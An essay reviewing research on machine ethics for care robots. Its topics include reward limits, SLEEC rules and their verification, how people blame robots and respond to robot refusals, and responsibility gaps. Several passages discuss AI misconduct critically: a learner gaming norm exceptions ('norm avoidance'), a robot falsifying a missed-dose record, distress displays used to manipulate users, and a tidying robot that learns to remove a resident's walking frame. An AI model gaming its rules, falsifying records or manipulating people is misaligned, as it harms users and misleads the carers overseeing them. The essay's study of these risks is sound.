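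We also judge an act by what the agent would have done in other circumstances. If the robot skipped a lunchtime reminder while the user was on the phone, we want to know whether it would have given the reminder had the user been free before deciding if it was right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that ordinary reward functions typically cannot express tasks that depend on what an agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to the starting point. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that some other tasks have no suitable reward function.

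Skalse and Abate use a strict standard, under which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks every policy correctly, including the bad ones. They chose it because real robots seldom find the best policy. If the reward only has to rank the right policy highest, a suitable reward exists for any policy that picks one fixed action in each state. The robot in the hall fails even this easier test. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* defined tasks in other ways, for instance as a set of acceptable policies. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that the limits it found apply to rewards defined on the environment's own states, so adding memory can sometimes remove them.

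The last objection is that nobody can cite a reward function as a reason for acting. A person in a queue can say that she wants a ticket, or that this is how queues work. A robot that learned to queue purely from observation could say only that people stood like this, or that standing there scored well. Neither answer would satisfy someone the robot had just pushed past, or help an engineer see what to correct.

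### Learning inside written limits

Arnold and colleagues still want robots to learn, because they think nobody could write out all of morality by hand. In their hybrid design, engineers write norms in logic, each stating what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden under a given condition. The robot then learns to maximise its reward using only the behaviour that satisfies the norms as far as possible. In their example, a robot on a three-by-three grid can finish at either of two squares, but the one that is easier to reach is forbidden. An ordinary learner goes there anyway, while a learner given a one-line prohibition reaches the other square.

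With a written prohibition, the robot also doesn't have to try a harmful act, such as stabbing someone, to learn how bad it is. For norms about the order of events, engineers can use temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" and "next". The robot could acquire further norms from spoken instructions or by inferring a rule, rather than a reward, from examples. Arnold and colleagues call this kind of inference a challenging problem.

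A robot behaves very differently when it treats a written norm as a strict limit than when it weighs violations against other goals. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm pushed a cube across a grid whose central square was off limits without a permit. Each version of the robot made 400 runs. The version that ignored the law obeyed this rule in 11% of runs. The version that subtracted a fixed amount from a plan's value for every predicted violation obeyed it in 45%, and the version that discarded any plan predicted to break the rule obeyed it in 66%. This strictest version also reached its goal in only 66% of runs, compared with 96% for the version that subtracted a fixed amount.

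In hybrid designs, a learner may also game norms that have exceptions, for instance by bringing about the exception. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this norm avoidance. The ALMI robot's rules, for example, let it postpone a mealtime reminder if the user is busy. A version that lost points for interrupting the user could learn to start a conversation just before lunch, so that she is busy when the reminder is due.

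### The case for learned values

In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) replied to Arnold and colleagues that listing every ethical situation by hand would take too much work. They assume that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are doing, so a robot could learn from records of people shopping, jogging or wandering. While the robot learns its own task, it loses points for favouring an action that people in the same situation almost never take, and gains points for shifting towards one that they nearly always take.

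The test used a simulated robot that had to fetch milk from the far corner of a ten-by-ten room containing 16 babies, five of them crying. The task itself rewarded only speed. When it also received the extra points, the robot learned to walk around the quiet babies and comfort crying ones, and it comforted more of them than the simulated people did.

The human behaviour in Wu and Lin's experiment came from a computer program that wandered at random but obeyed two rules about babies 95% of the time. The experiment shows that a robot can recover good rules from behaviour that already follows them, but not that real crowds behave well enough to learn from. Wu and Lin also claim to have solved the problem of time by having the robot keep only recent records, so that it drops norms people have abandoned. That helps with norms that change, but the robot in the hall needs norms that refer to the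 past.

A more cautious kind of learner starts out unsure what its user wants. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one score, but only the person knows what earns points. The machine has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction, because each of these can help it learn what earns points. This answers part of the criticism, since such a robot could ask why the carer had shut the door. Early versions handled at most about ten possible scoring rules. *AssistanceZero* (2025) worked with roughly 10^400, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a version in which the person and machine interact repeatedly.

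*The Specification Trap* (2025) says assistance games handle uncertainty well but objects that they still assume a single score can represent a person's values. The objection draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values have no common measure. If Berlin was right, no single score can represent a woman's wish to be both safe and unobserved, and asking her more questions will not produce one.

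Language models have changed this dispute, because developers can now describe the values they want in prose. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it contains. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models should "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". Unlike a reward function, a model trained this way can give a reason for an action in words, although the words may not describe what produced the action.

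The document concedes that relying on judgement makes a system somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate. It recommends clear rules where errors would be very serious, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Calling for help after a fall fits this description, because a mistake can kill and a relative may have reasons to talk the robot out of calling.

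### From a principle to a rule a machine can check

A SLEEC rule is a machine-readable rule drawn from social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms. Its stated exceptions, called defeaters, are conditions that cancel or change what the rule requires. In a standard example, a nursing home robot should open the curtains when a user asks. If she is undressed, it should keep them closed and tell her why. If she is undressed and highly distressed, it should open them.

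A rule that uses "unless" can leave a gap. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) point out that "open the curtains unless she is undressed" does not settle what to do if she *is* undressed. The rule writer needs to add that instruction after "in which case".

Calinescu and colleagues set out a process for producing such rules and checking that a robot follows them. It begins with a list of what the robot can sense and do, such as detecting a fall or calling emergency support. The team then chooses the principles that are relevant to these abilities, such as preventing harm and respecting the user's autonomy.

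A robot cannot detect autonomy directly, so the team chooses a stand-in that it can detect. The ALMI robot uses the user's assent, which it establishes by asking her and recognising her answer. This makes autonomy testable but narrows its meaning, since a frightened or confused person may say yes or no without really deciding. The team may also have to return to the first step if the robot needs a new ability to detect the stand-in.

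Ethicists, lawyers, engineers, users and others then write the rules. Two of the ALMI rules are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless she does not assent, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Software then checks the rules. One tool looks for pairs of rules that the robot cannot always obey together and for rules that add nothing. Another looks for harms the rules fail to prevent and useful actions they block. The second tool found a serious fault in the rule about falls. An unconscious woman cannot assent, so the rule forbade the robot to call for help, and nothing required it to call later. Calinescu and colleagues fixed this by applying the ban only when the user is responsive, so the robot must be able to ask whether she is all right and recognise when she doesn't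 answer.

After engineers have built the rules into the robot's training and its runtime checks, the last step is to verify the design. One ALMI design let the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The verification tool found that if the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, the robot would take three minutes to abandon the errand and two more to get her assent and call for help, which would be one minute too late. Testers might not have thought of that combination of events. Calinescu and colleagues want the team to stop the project if it cannot complete a step, and they count stopping as a good outcome.

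### A fall, a refusal and a fire

Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and immediately refuses help, so the robot must not call until minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1, the robot must call by minute 3, and it will break one rule or the other. The same conflict arises with any alarm before minute 2, because the robot must call within two minutes of an alarm. If the alarm sounds later, the robot can obey both rules, but it may have to wait until minute 4 to call even if the kitchen is on fire.

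Calinescu and colleagues propose cutting the ban to one minute. They also propose an explicit exception for fire, which they describe at the implementation stage as giving the smoke alarm priority over the ban. The table compares the two repairs, with times in minutes and seconds after the fall.

| What happens | Original rules | Ban cut to one minute | Four-minute ban with a fire exception |
|---|---|---|---|
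| She refuses and there is no fire | No call until 4:00 | No call until 1:00 | No call until 4:00 |
| Alarm at 0:30 | No permitted time to call | Call between 1:00 and 2:30 | Call between 0:30 and 2:30 |
| Alarm at 1:00 | No permitted time to call | Call between 1:00 and 3:00 | Call between 1:00 and 3:00 |
| Gas leak at 1:00, which no rule mentions | No call until 4:00 | May call at once | No call until 4:00 |

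Shortening the ban removes the conflict, but the user's refusal now holds for one minute instead of four after every fall, even though most falls do not coincide with a fire. The ban is also shorter than necessary, since any ban under two minutes would always leave the robot some time to call.

With the exception, the robot overrides her refusal only if there is a fire. Her claim to have the refusal respected is much weaker then, because she was refusing help with a fall and a fire also endangers her neighbours. The robot has to keep checking for a fire throughout the four minutes, because nothing was burning when she fell. A false alarm from burnt toast would still override her refusal, so her right to refuse depends on how accurate the smoke detector is.

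The exception is the better fix for any emergency the designers can name. The short ban's one advantage, shown in the last row, is that it limits the damage from emergencies they forgot. The revised rules combine the one-minute ban with priority for the smoke alarm. With that priority in place, fire is no longer a reason to keep the ban short, so the designers would need another reason to take three minutes from the user.

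Neither repair gives her a lasting right to refuse. Once the ban ends, the rule neither requires nor forbids a call, so the robot may call for help even if she still objects.

### Enforcing rules while a robot works

A robot whose design passed verification can still go wrong in use, and its users' needs can change. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built software that runs alongside a robot and applies SLEEC rules continuously. One part turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the user is asleep". Another works out which duties the rules impose, and a third turns them into tasks that override what the robot had planned. Staff can replace the rules without rewriting the robot's main program.

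The researchers wrote nine rules for a humanoid that helps patients with diabetes through exercises and meals. In 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, the software always produced the duty the rules required. It took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. The time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but the software remains fast enough for rule sets of realistic size.

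These tests used simulated readings on a small wheeled robot, so they show that the software applies the rules correctly when it has the right facts. The researchers also tried one rule on ARI, a humanoid from PAL Robotics, and the robot performed the right actions. The ARI prototype does not yet handle time limits, so it could not enforce the ALMI rules about falls and fires.

A perfect score also does not show that the rules mean what their authors intended. Under one of the nine rules, the robot should remind a patient who is not ready for a meal. If she is asleep, it should gently wake her, but if she is in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, it should let her sleep and inform the nurse. If she is at risk of hypoglycaemia, dangerously low blood sugar, it should alert the nurse. But the software applies an exception only if all the earlier ones also hold, so a patient who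 is at risk but awake gets only a reminder. In Calinescu and colleagues' reading, the robot follows the last exception that holds, so it would alert the nurse. The tests could not reveal this discrepancy because their expected answers used the same reading as the software.

### Cases that no rule foresaw

Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every circumstance. Their checking tools help only with dangers that somebody has listed. The revised rule for falls depends on whether the user is responsive and whether she assents. A woman who has fallen might say that her long-dead mother is coming to help her up. She is responsive and does not assent, so the robot must respect her refusal for as long as the ban lasts, even though she may not be fit to make that decision.

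De Sanctis and colleagues count a robot as behaving ethically whenever none of its rules is triggered, provided that the rules are complete. They acknowledge that their own rules may not be. An incomplete set is dangerous mainly because no rule is triggered when the robot meets a situation the rules don't cover, so its log looks the same as when no ethical problem has arisen.

A language model would be more likely to detect that something is wrong with the woman's answer. Letting it decide only where the written rules give no instruction would not help here, because the rules for falls do give one, and it may be wrong. A safer arrangement would let the model flag doubts about whether a rule's conditions hold and ask a person to check, but would not let it cancel a duty to call for help. Even this arrangement would not fully respect her refusal.

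### Correct rules applied to wrong facts

The rule for falls depends on three readings: whether the user is on the floor, whether she is responsive and whether she assents. If each were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, at least one would be wrong in about one case in seven.

Waldner and colleagues measured this kind of failure in a simulated robot that had to judge a cube's position from camera images. The robot obeyed the law in 65% of runs, compared with 93% for a version with perfect information, so most of the violations came from poor perception. One rule required the robot to move the cube out of the central square if it entered. This duty took effect 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was outside the square. A compliance score does not record such false alarms, but a user would notice if her robot kept calling an ambulance while she was exercising.

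Treating the cube as slightly larger than it was, to allow for error, raised compliance to 89%. A care robot could use a similar margin when judging whether someone has fallen, but the margin would have to reduce one kind of error at the expense of the other. A robot that calls for help whenever there might have been a fall overrides more refusals, while one that waits for certainty leaves more injured people on the floor.

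Even if a robot sees perfectly, its engineers must decide what counts as a violation. Waldner and colleagues scored the same 400 runs in several ways. When they counted only where the cube's centre came to rest, the robot obeyed the ban on the central square in 98% of runs. When they counted any part of the cube at any point on its path, it obeyed in 66%. Someone who wrote "keep out of the central square" would probably not have realised there was a choice to make. "On the floor" has the same problem, since the user may be kneeling to look under the bed.

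### Whose values the rules express

A written rule has authors, and a user who dislikes it can find out what it requires. When a robot learns from behaviour, its values come from whoever appears most often in its data, and nobody has to defend them. This advantage of rules depends on who writes them. The process that Calinescu and colleagues describe calls for a wide range of people, including users. But the research team wrote the nine rules for patients with diabetes, then interviewed four academics and no patients or nurses. All four academics had published on SLEEC rules.

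Four specialists disagreed about why a rule forbids the robot to share a patient's data without her consent. Two thought the rule protects her autonomy, while another considered it simply a legal requirement, and the team chose the legal explanation. The robot behaves the same way under either explanation, but the difference would matter if the law changed, because a rule that exists only to satisfy the law could then be removed.

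*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) lets users define vague words in a rule, such as "undressed". The user gives each kind of clothing a value between 0 and 1 and sets a threshold for being dressed. In the paper's example, the rule is to keep the curtains closed while the user is undressed, and the threshold is 0.8. A nightgown (0.8) is enough on its own, and a T-shirt (0.4) and trousers (0.5) are enough together. One sock and a hat come to only 0.23, so the curtains stay closed. Another user could choose different numbers without changing the rule.

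The ban on calling after a fall could work in the same way, with the user choosing its length while she is well. A user who hates fuss might choose four minutes or much longer, while one who has spent a night on the bathroom floor might choose no ban at all. Users should not be able to remove the exception for fire, because a fire would also endanger the people upstairs.

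## How people judge robots and are influenced by them

A user who has chosen the rule her robot follows for falls will still argue with it, scold it for interrupting and sometimes give it an order it should refuse. In two experiments, how wrong people thought an act was depended partly on how a robot had replied when asked to do it.

### Blame for a robot that does nothing

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to compare people's moral judgements about a human and a robot in the same situation. In two online experiments, 316 people judged a dilemma in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will hit a wall. The agent, either a repairman or an advanced repair robot, can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice the one miner,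 and blamed it more if it didn't. They blamed the human more for switching the train than for doing nothing, even though they generally thought switching was permissible.

Later studies support the finding about blame better than the one about expectations. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, reanalysed the first 2015 experiment and found that 73.5% of participants thought the robot was permitted to switch the train, against 65.4% for the human. With only 127 people, a difference of that size could easily be chance, and it disappeared in later American replications. The extra blame for a robot that does not intervene did recur, but the effect was small, averaging a quarter of a standard deviation across a series of American studies with more than 3,000 participants.

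Komatsu and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 503 Japanese adults read the story about the switch. In the second, 712 Japanese students and 422 Americans read a version in which the agent can stop the train only by opening a chute, through which a worker falls to his death. The table gives the average blame ratings from a slider, where higher numbers mean more blame.

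| Experiment | Human intervenes | Robot intervenes | Human holds back | Robot holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, Japan | 38.3 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Chute, Japan and US | 41.2 | 42.4 | 14.3 | 23.7 |

People blamed the robot more than the human for not intervening, and blamed the two about equally for intervening. But they blamed the robot more for intervening, which killed one person, than for letting four die, so these results don't show that people want robots to make such sacrifices. The difference between robot and human in blame for not intervening was not statistically significant in the American sample alone. It was much clearer among participants who had said that intervening was permissible, at just under 17 points in both countries.

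The effect also depends on details that have little to do with morality. When Malle and Scheutz added drawings to the story in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, people showed this pattern of blame for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanoid one. Wording that drew attention to the potential victim could also remove the effect.

Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine themselves in the repairman's place and see why he hesitated, but find this harder with a robot. In *AI in the Sky*, a study of a decision about a lethal strike, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) offer the related explanation that people less readily see a machine as part of a social structure, so they are less likely to accept justifications that depend on such a structure.

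According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), researchers who ran more than 80 randomised experiments concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. But people also consider whom a robot saves, not only how many. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, about a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent accident victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident.

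A care robot also refrains from acting when it respects its user's refusal of help after a fall. If she turns out to have broken her hip, her family may blame the robot more than they would have blamed a human carer who did the same. The mining studies are only weak evidence for this, since none of the miners had refused help. But a manufacturer that expects such blame has a reason to make its robots call for help too readily.

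### What a question implies

If someone asks for "the cup" and there are two, a robot should ask which one. Robots that could ask such questions typically did so as soon as they detected an ambiguity, before other software checked whether the request was acceptable. A robot told to punch a student might therefore ask which student, even if it would never punch anyone.

Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested how such a question affects people who hear it. Their 58 participants first watched a video in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, says that a colleague's experiment has been running all night on a laboratory computer. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers. Most thought it was wrong, and the average rating was about 2.

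Half the participants then watched someone ask Pepper to inspect "the computer", and the other half saw it asked to knock "the computer" over. In both videos, Pepper asked whether it should do this to the computer on the left or the one on the right. When participants again rated how permissible it was to knock over a computer, the ratings of those who had seen the knocking request had shifted towards permissible by about one standard deviation more than the others' ratings. They were also more likely to think that the robot would consider it permissible.

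Jackson and Williams admit that the question may not have caused the change. Only one group heard a person ask the robot to knock over a computer, and the request alone, or repeated exposure to the idea, could have made the act seem more normal.

*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) reports their next experiment, which removed the first of these doubts. Eighty people watched an office worker, alone with a Pepper robot, decide that he deserved a bonus and ask it to steal the cash box. In one video, the robot asked whether he meant the green box or the red one. In the other, it said that it could steal neither because stealing was forbidden. People who heard the question considered the theft more permissible than people who heard the refusal. The data were about 19 times more likely if the robot's reply made a difference in this direction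 than if it made none.

However, nobody rated the theft before watching, so the refusal may have strengthened the norm, and the question may not have weakened it. Both studies also measured opinions straight after a short video, so neither shows that the effect lasts or that anyone would go on to steal.

Jackson and Williams explain the effect with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people in a cooperative conversation ask only for information they need. If a robot asks which cash box to take, it presumably means to take one. They propose that the robot simulate every interpretation of a request before it speaks. If several are acceptable, it asks only about those. If only one is acceptable, it announces its assumption and acts on it, for example by fetching the plastic vase and explaining that it may not touch the fragile one. If none is acceptable, it refuses and gives its reasons.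 The method has trouble with very vague requests, such as "take the thing to the place", which can have thousands of interpretations.

### Grounds for refusing an order

Few people object when a machine reports that it can't do something, though a robot that says no may sound alarming. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions an order should meet before a robot accepts it. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, and be free to do it now. Its role must oblige it to obey this person in this matter, and the act must not violate a norm.

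The first three are uncontroversial. An example in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) makes the importance of roles clearer. A care-home resident asks a robot to follow her to her room, and it goes, although its job is to stay available in the common area. Helping her isn't wrong in itself, but it leaves other residents without a robot. In another example, a contractor asks a robot for one more plank, and the robot tears one off the neighbour's fence.

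A robot's refusal can also start a conversation. In a demonstration by Briggs and Scheutz, a small humanoid called Nao stood near the edge of a desk, and a person told it to walk forward. It declined because there was nothing ahead to support it. When the person repeated the order, it objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked. This is a good model for overruling a robot, because the person addressed the specific danger, as Alt recommends, instead of just insisting. A weakness is that the robot took the person's word.

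Briggs and colleagues also describe experiments on whether people take a robot's objections seriously. Participants told a Nao robot to knock down towers of soda cans, including a red one that it had apparently just finished building. It obeyed until they chose the red tower, then protested, and showed distress if they persisted. After three repeated requests it gave in. Between a third and a half of the participants stopped before it did. Results were similar when the robot didn't look human and when the protests were written.

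A hidden person controlled the robots in these experiments, so the results show how people respond to a robot's objection but not whether a robot can tell when to object. Participants also had nothing to lose by sparing a tower of cans. More worryingly, the robot had no good moral reason to protect the tower. If a show of distress is enough to change people's minds, a manufacturer could use one to stop a customer from cancelling a subscription. Williams (2023), in *Voice in the Machine*, warns that a body makes a robot more persuasive and speech makes it seem more intelligent, so people may listen to it even when it is not trustworthy.

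### How blunt a refusal should be

Refusing an order on moral grounds implies criticism of the person who gave it. Linguists call this a threat to the person's *face*, the self-image that people want others to respect. Briggs and colleagues proposed that the threat should be proportional to how wrong the order is, and tested the idea with 58 people.

In the study's videos, the robot Pepper teaches two people to play the board game Battleship. One leaves the room, and the other asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent player's wallet for money. Pepper either asks whether the player should really be requesting this or says that it is wrong to ask. Every participant saw all four combinations of request and response.

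Participants found the rebuke much too harsh for the request for a hint, and it was the only reply that clearly made them like the robot less. They found the gentle question too mild for the request involving the wallet, though the evidence for this was weaker. So when it is unclear how serious a request is, a robot should probably give the milder reply, at least if staying on good terms with people matters.

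Neither reply changed how permissible people thought the requests were. Like "the green one or the red one?", the gentle reply was a question, but it didn't suggest that the robot might comply. Apparent willingness to break a norm seems to be what weakens it, so a robot can be polite as long as it makes clear that it will not comply.

How polite a robot should be may also depend on the setting. Briggs and colleagues cite research in which very polite wording made robots more persuasive with children but less persuasive in healthcare, where direct wording worked better. They expect the robot's status and the presence of onlookers to matter too. For example, a user may accept in private a correction that would humiliate her in front of her daughter. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) reports that its authors knew of no earlier computational model of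 how people judge what response is proportionate.

Briggs and colleagues advised against letting language models such as GPT-3 word refusals, because these models had no explicit account of how listeners would take them. That advice is dated, since language models can now easily produce a courteous refusal, but the concern behind it still applies. The robots in these experiments gave fixed replies, and small differences in wording changed how people reacted. A language model may word its refusal differently each time, so developers would need to test a wide range of its replies, including those it gives after someone has asked three times.

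### A missed dose

Suppose a woman takes a tablet for high blood pressure at eight every morning, and her care robot records each dose. One day she forgets, and she asks the robot to hide this from the nurse who is coming at eleven.

If the robot silently complies by recording the tablet as taken, the nurse may measure high blood pressure, see a perfect record and conclude that the medicine is too weak. The doctor could then prescribe a stronger dose, which might make the woman faint. She would also learn that her robot will falsify records, which should make her wonder what it hides from her. Leaving the entry blank and saying nothing is less serious, but it still misleads the nurse if the robot normally reports missed doses.

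A question could be the best or the worst reply, depending on what the robot asks. "Shall I mark it as taken or leave it blank?" has the same fault as asking which cash box to steal, because it implies that a false record is an option. "Have the tablets been making you feel unwell?" doesn't imply this, and it may also reveal that she skipped the tablet because it makes her dizzy, which the nurse needs to know.

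A robot could refuse tactfully by saying, "I can't record it as taken. Would you like to tell her yourself?" A rebuke would be out of proportion to forgetting a tablet and being embarrassed about it. The refusal's first sentence is direct, as the research on healthcare recommends, and its second gives the person who forgot a way to keep her dignity.

She may answer that she doesn't want anybody to tell the nurse. She could be asking the robot to lie, to avoid the nurse's questions, or only not to raise the subject. Under Jackson and Williams's method, the robot would rule out lying and discuss the other two options. Whether it may keep quiet depends on what she agreed to earlier. If she chose to share her medicine record with the nurse, the robot should tell her that it will leave the true entry where the nurse can see it. If she never agreed to that, she may keep her health information private,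 and the robot can tell the nurse to ask her directly, though an experienced nurse will probably guess why.

Reporting the missed dose at once gives the nurse the most information. It is the right response if missing the medicine could be dangerous within hours, as with insulin, or if the woman can no longer understand the risk. Even then, the robot should normally tell her before it calls. For a single blood pressure tablet, an immediate report seems excessive and could easily backfire, because next time she might drop the tablet down the sink and tell the robot she had swallowed it. Neither the robot nor the nurse would then know she had missed a dose.

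For an ordinary missed dose, the tactful refusal is therefore the best of the four replies, ideally followed by the question about how she feels. This conclusion is based on argument, not an experiment with patients. Researchers could test it by showing people videos of the replies and asking what they thought of the robot, whether hiding a dose was acceptable, and whether they would be honest with the robot next time.

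### Whether to design for blame

Some philosophers think that the ways people blame one another are a poor model for dealing with robots. In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) argue that people often confuse moral norms with social ones, and that social norms often reflect who has power. They cite Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to return his friend Jim to slavery because his society says so. When someone gets angry at a robot, the robot may have done something wrong, or it may only have been less obliging than the person expects a servant or a woman to be.

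Stedtler and Leventi also worry about who has to make up for a robot's errors. Researchers have found that construction workers, service staff and passers-by do unplanned work to accommodate delivery robots in public places. If a care robot with a female voice keeps making mistakes, people may come to expect the women around it to put things right, and blame them when they don't. Stedtler and Leventi present this as a risk that needs research. They cite evidence that people's behaviour towards robots can carry over to humans, but no study that measures such a shift in blame.

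Blame can also shift to the user more directly. Suppose the robot postponed its eight o'clock reminder because the woman was on the phone, and then never gave it. A report that "the patient missed her dose" would be true, but it would make her look careless when the robot was partly at fault. An honest report would have to include the missed reminder.

Malle and Scheutz could reply that people blame both imagined and real robots, whether or not philosophers think they should. Komatsu and colleagues cite research in which about two thirds of people held a robot morally accountable for a mild wrong during a social interaction. In their own chute experiment, only 19% of the Japanese and 25% of the Americans who read about a robot rejected it as a target of moral judgement, for instance because it only follows its program.

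These figures may overstate how naturally people blame robots. The researchers asked how much blame the robot deserved, and the question didn't mention its designer or owner. Participants could choose "no blame at all", but if they thought someone else was responsible, they had to say so in their own words. Even so, enough people blame robots that designers have to plan for it, whether or not a machine ever deserves blame.

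Stedtler and Leventi cite a finding that people prefer a robot that blames itself for a mistake to one that blames them or the team. A robot that always blamed itself would therefore be popular, but it would mislead people whenever the real cause was a faulty update or a nurse's wrong entry. It would be better for the robot to say what went wrong, as far as it knows, and who can fix it. Stedtler and Leventi also want designers to use some errors to disrupt stereotypes rather than smooth over every error. That might work in an art project, but it is a bad idea for a robot that handles medicine.

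### Whether people's expectations should set the standard

In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle says a robot should learn the norms of its community, as a newborn child does. This is also practical, because people will not trust or keep a robot whose conduct they find outrageous, and it can't help them if they have switched it off.

But people don't hold robots to a single standard. In the chute experiment, 51% of the Japanese participants thought the robot was permitted to intervene and 40% thought the human was, while the Americans made hardly any distinction. A designer who followed the studies of appearance might have to change a robot's rules after someone gave it a more human-looking body. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found in a series of studies that people don't want machines to make moral decisions in driving,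 law, medicine or war, partly because machines lack a complete mind. Yet people also blame a robot for failing to intervene. The two attitudes are compatible, since someone may want to keep robots out of such situations and still expect one that is already there to act, but by then its designer can't satisfy both.

Some expectations are also unfair. Briggs and colleagues repeated the Battleship experiment with 118 people and varied the gender of the robot and of the person giving the order. Male participants liked a male-presenting robot more after it refused firmly, but liked a female-presenting robot less. A company that followed its customers' preferences would make its female-voiced robots more submissive. Stedtler and Leventi object that this could reinforce the prejudice behind those preferences.

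People's expectations are a better guide to how a robot should speak than to what it should be willing to do. If people take a robot's question as a sign of willingness, the robot has to allow for that, even if its software implies no such willingness. But popularity is a poor test of whether a robot may falsify a medical record. Users surveyed might well favour a robot that covers up missed doses, because they would probably imagine being the patient rather than the nurse who has to work out why the patient's blood pressure has gone up.

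## Who is responsible for what a machine does

Many people will tell a researcher how much blame a robot deserves for a harm, but this doesn't establish whether a robot can deserve blame at all, who owes the injured person an explanation, or who should pay. The word "responsible" is used for all of these, so it is easy to establish one and assume the others.

### One accident, four kinds of responsibility

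Suppose a robot tidies the residents' rooms in a care home at night. Staff thank it whenever the floors are clear, and over several weeks it learns to put away more and more. One night it folds the walking frame beside a resident's bed and leaves it behind the door. Later that night she reaches for the frame, finds nothing there, falls and breaks her hip.

A software company supplied the language model that plans the robot's actions. The robot maker added the ability to learn from staff and can change the software remotely. The care home bought the robot so it could have one nurse on duty at night instead of two. The nurse received a message on her tablet that the robot had moved something in the room, but it was one of about sixty such messages that night. The resident had asked the robot to keep her room tidy.

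To *cause* a harm, someone or something only has to contribute to the events that produce it. The robot caused the fall by moving the frame, and everyone else, including the resident, also contributed. A wet floor can cause a fall too, so causing harm does not imply wrongdoing.

*Blame* requires more. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) gives the standard conditions, that an agent is aware of the relevant consequences of an action and in control of performing it. Most people would also blame someone for consequences they should have known about. The nurse could hardly have followed up sixty messages, so she bears little blame, if any. The robot maker is harder to excuse if it never tested whether the robot would remove something a resident needs, because Azeem and colleagues had already found that all four chatbots they tested would accept an order to take away people's mobility aids.

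Someone who is *accountable* has a duty to explain and justify conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. They can have this duty without being to blame. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, cites Helen Nissenbaum's view that people can be accountable for what their subordinate, pet or device has done. The care home's manager therefore owes the resident an explanation even if the manager made no mistake. It also matters who someone is accountable to. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which is closely accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. A robot maker could likewise send the care home detailed reports and never reply to a resident.

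*Liability* is the legal duty to compensate for harm. A company can be liable without being to blame, and its insurer may pay despite having no part in the accident.

| | Caused the fall? | To blame? | Accountable to whom? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Indirectly | If it ignored a known fault | Robot maker, courts | If its model made the robot defective |
| Robot maker | Through its design | Probably, if it never tested for this | Care home, resident, courts | Yes if the robot was defective, even without fault |
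| Care home | By relying on the robot | If it cut staff carelessly | Resident, family, inspectors | If negligent, under national law |
| Nurse | By not checking the room | Hardly | Care home | Rarely, since employers usually pay |
| Resident | By asking for a tidy room | No | Nobody | No |
| Robot | Directly | Disputed | Disputed | No, since it owns nothing |

### The argument for a responsibility gap

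A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. The term comes from Andreas Matthias, whom The Irish Times (2023) describes as a programmer turned philosopher. In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour well enough to control it.
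2. The makers and operators of machines that learn in use cannot predict what those machines will do.
3. The makers and operators are therefore not responsible, either morally or legally.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. Giving up such machines is not a realistic option.

Society must therefore accept some harms for which nobody is responsible. Examples from ordinary machines make the first premise, that responsibility requires control, plausible. We blame a driver who steers into a wall, but not one whose brakes fail without warning, because that driver had lost control of the car.

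The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. In Sparrow's example, an aircraft run by an AI system deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, which defends the opposite conclusion, sets out the reasoning in detail:

1. It is unjust to fight a war in a way that leaves nobody responsible for wrongful killings.
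2. The programmers are not responsible if they took reasonable care and warned that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, since it makes choices they neither predicted nor encouraged.
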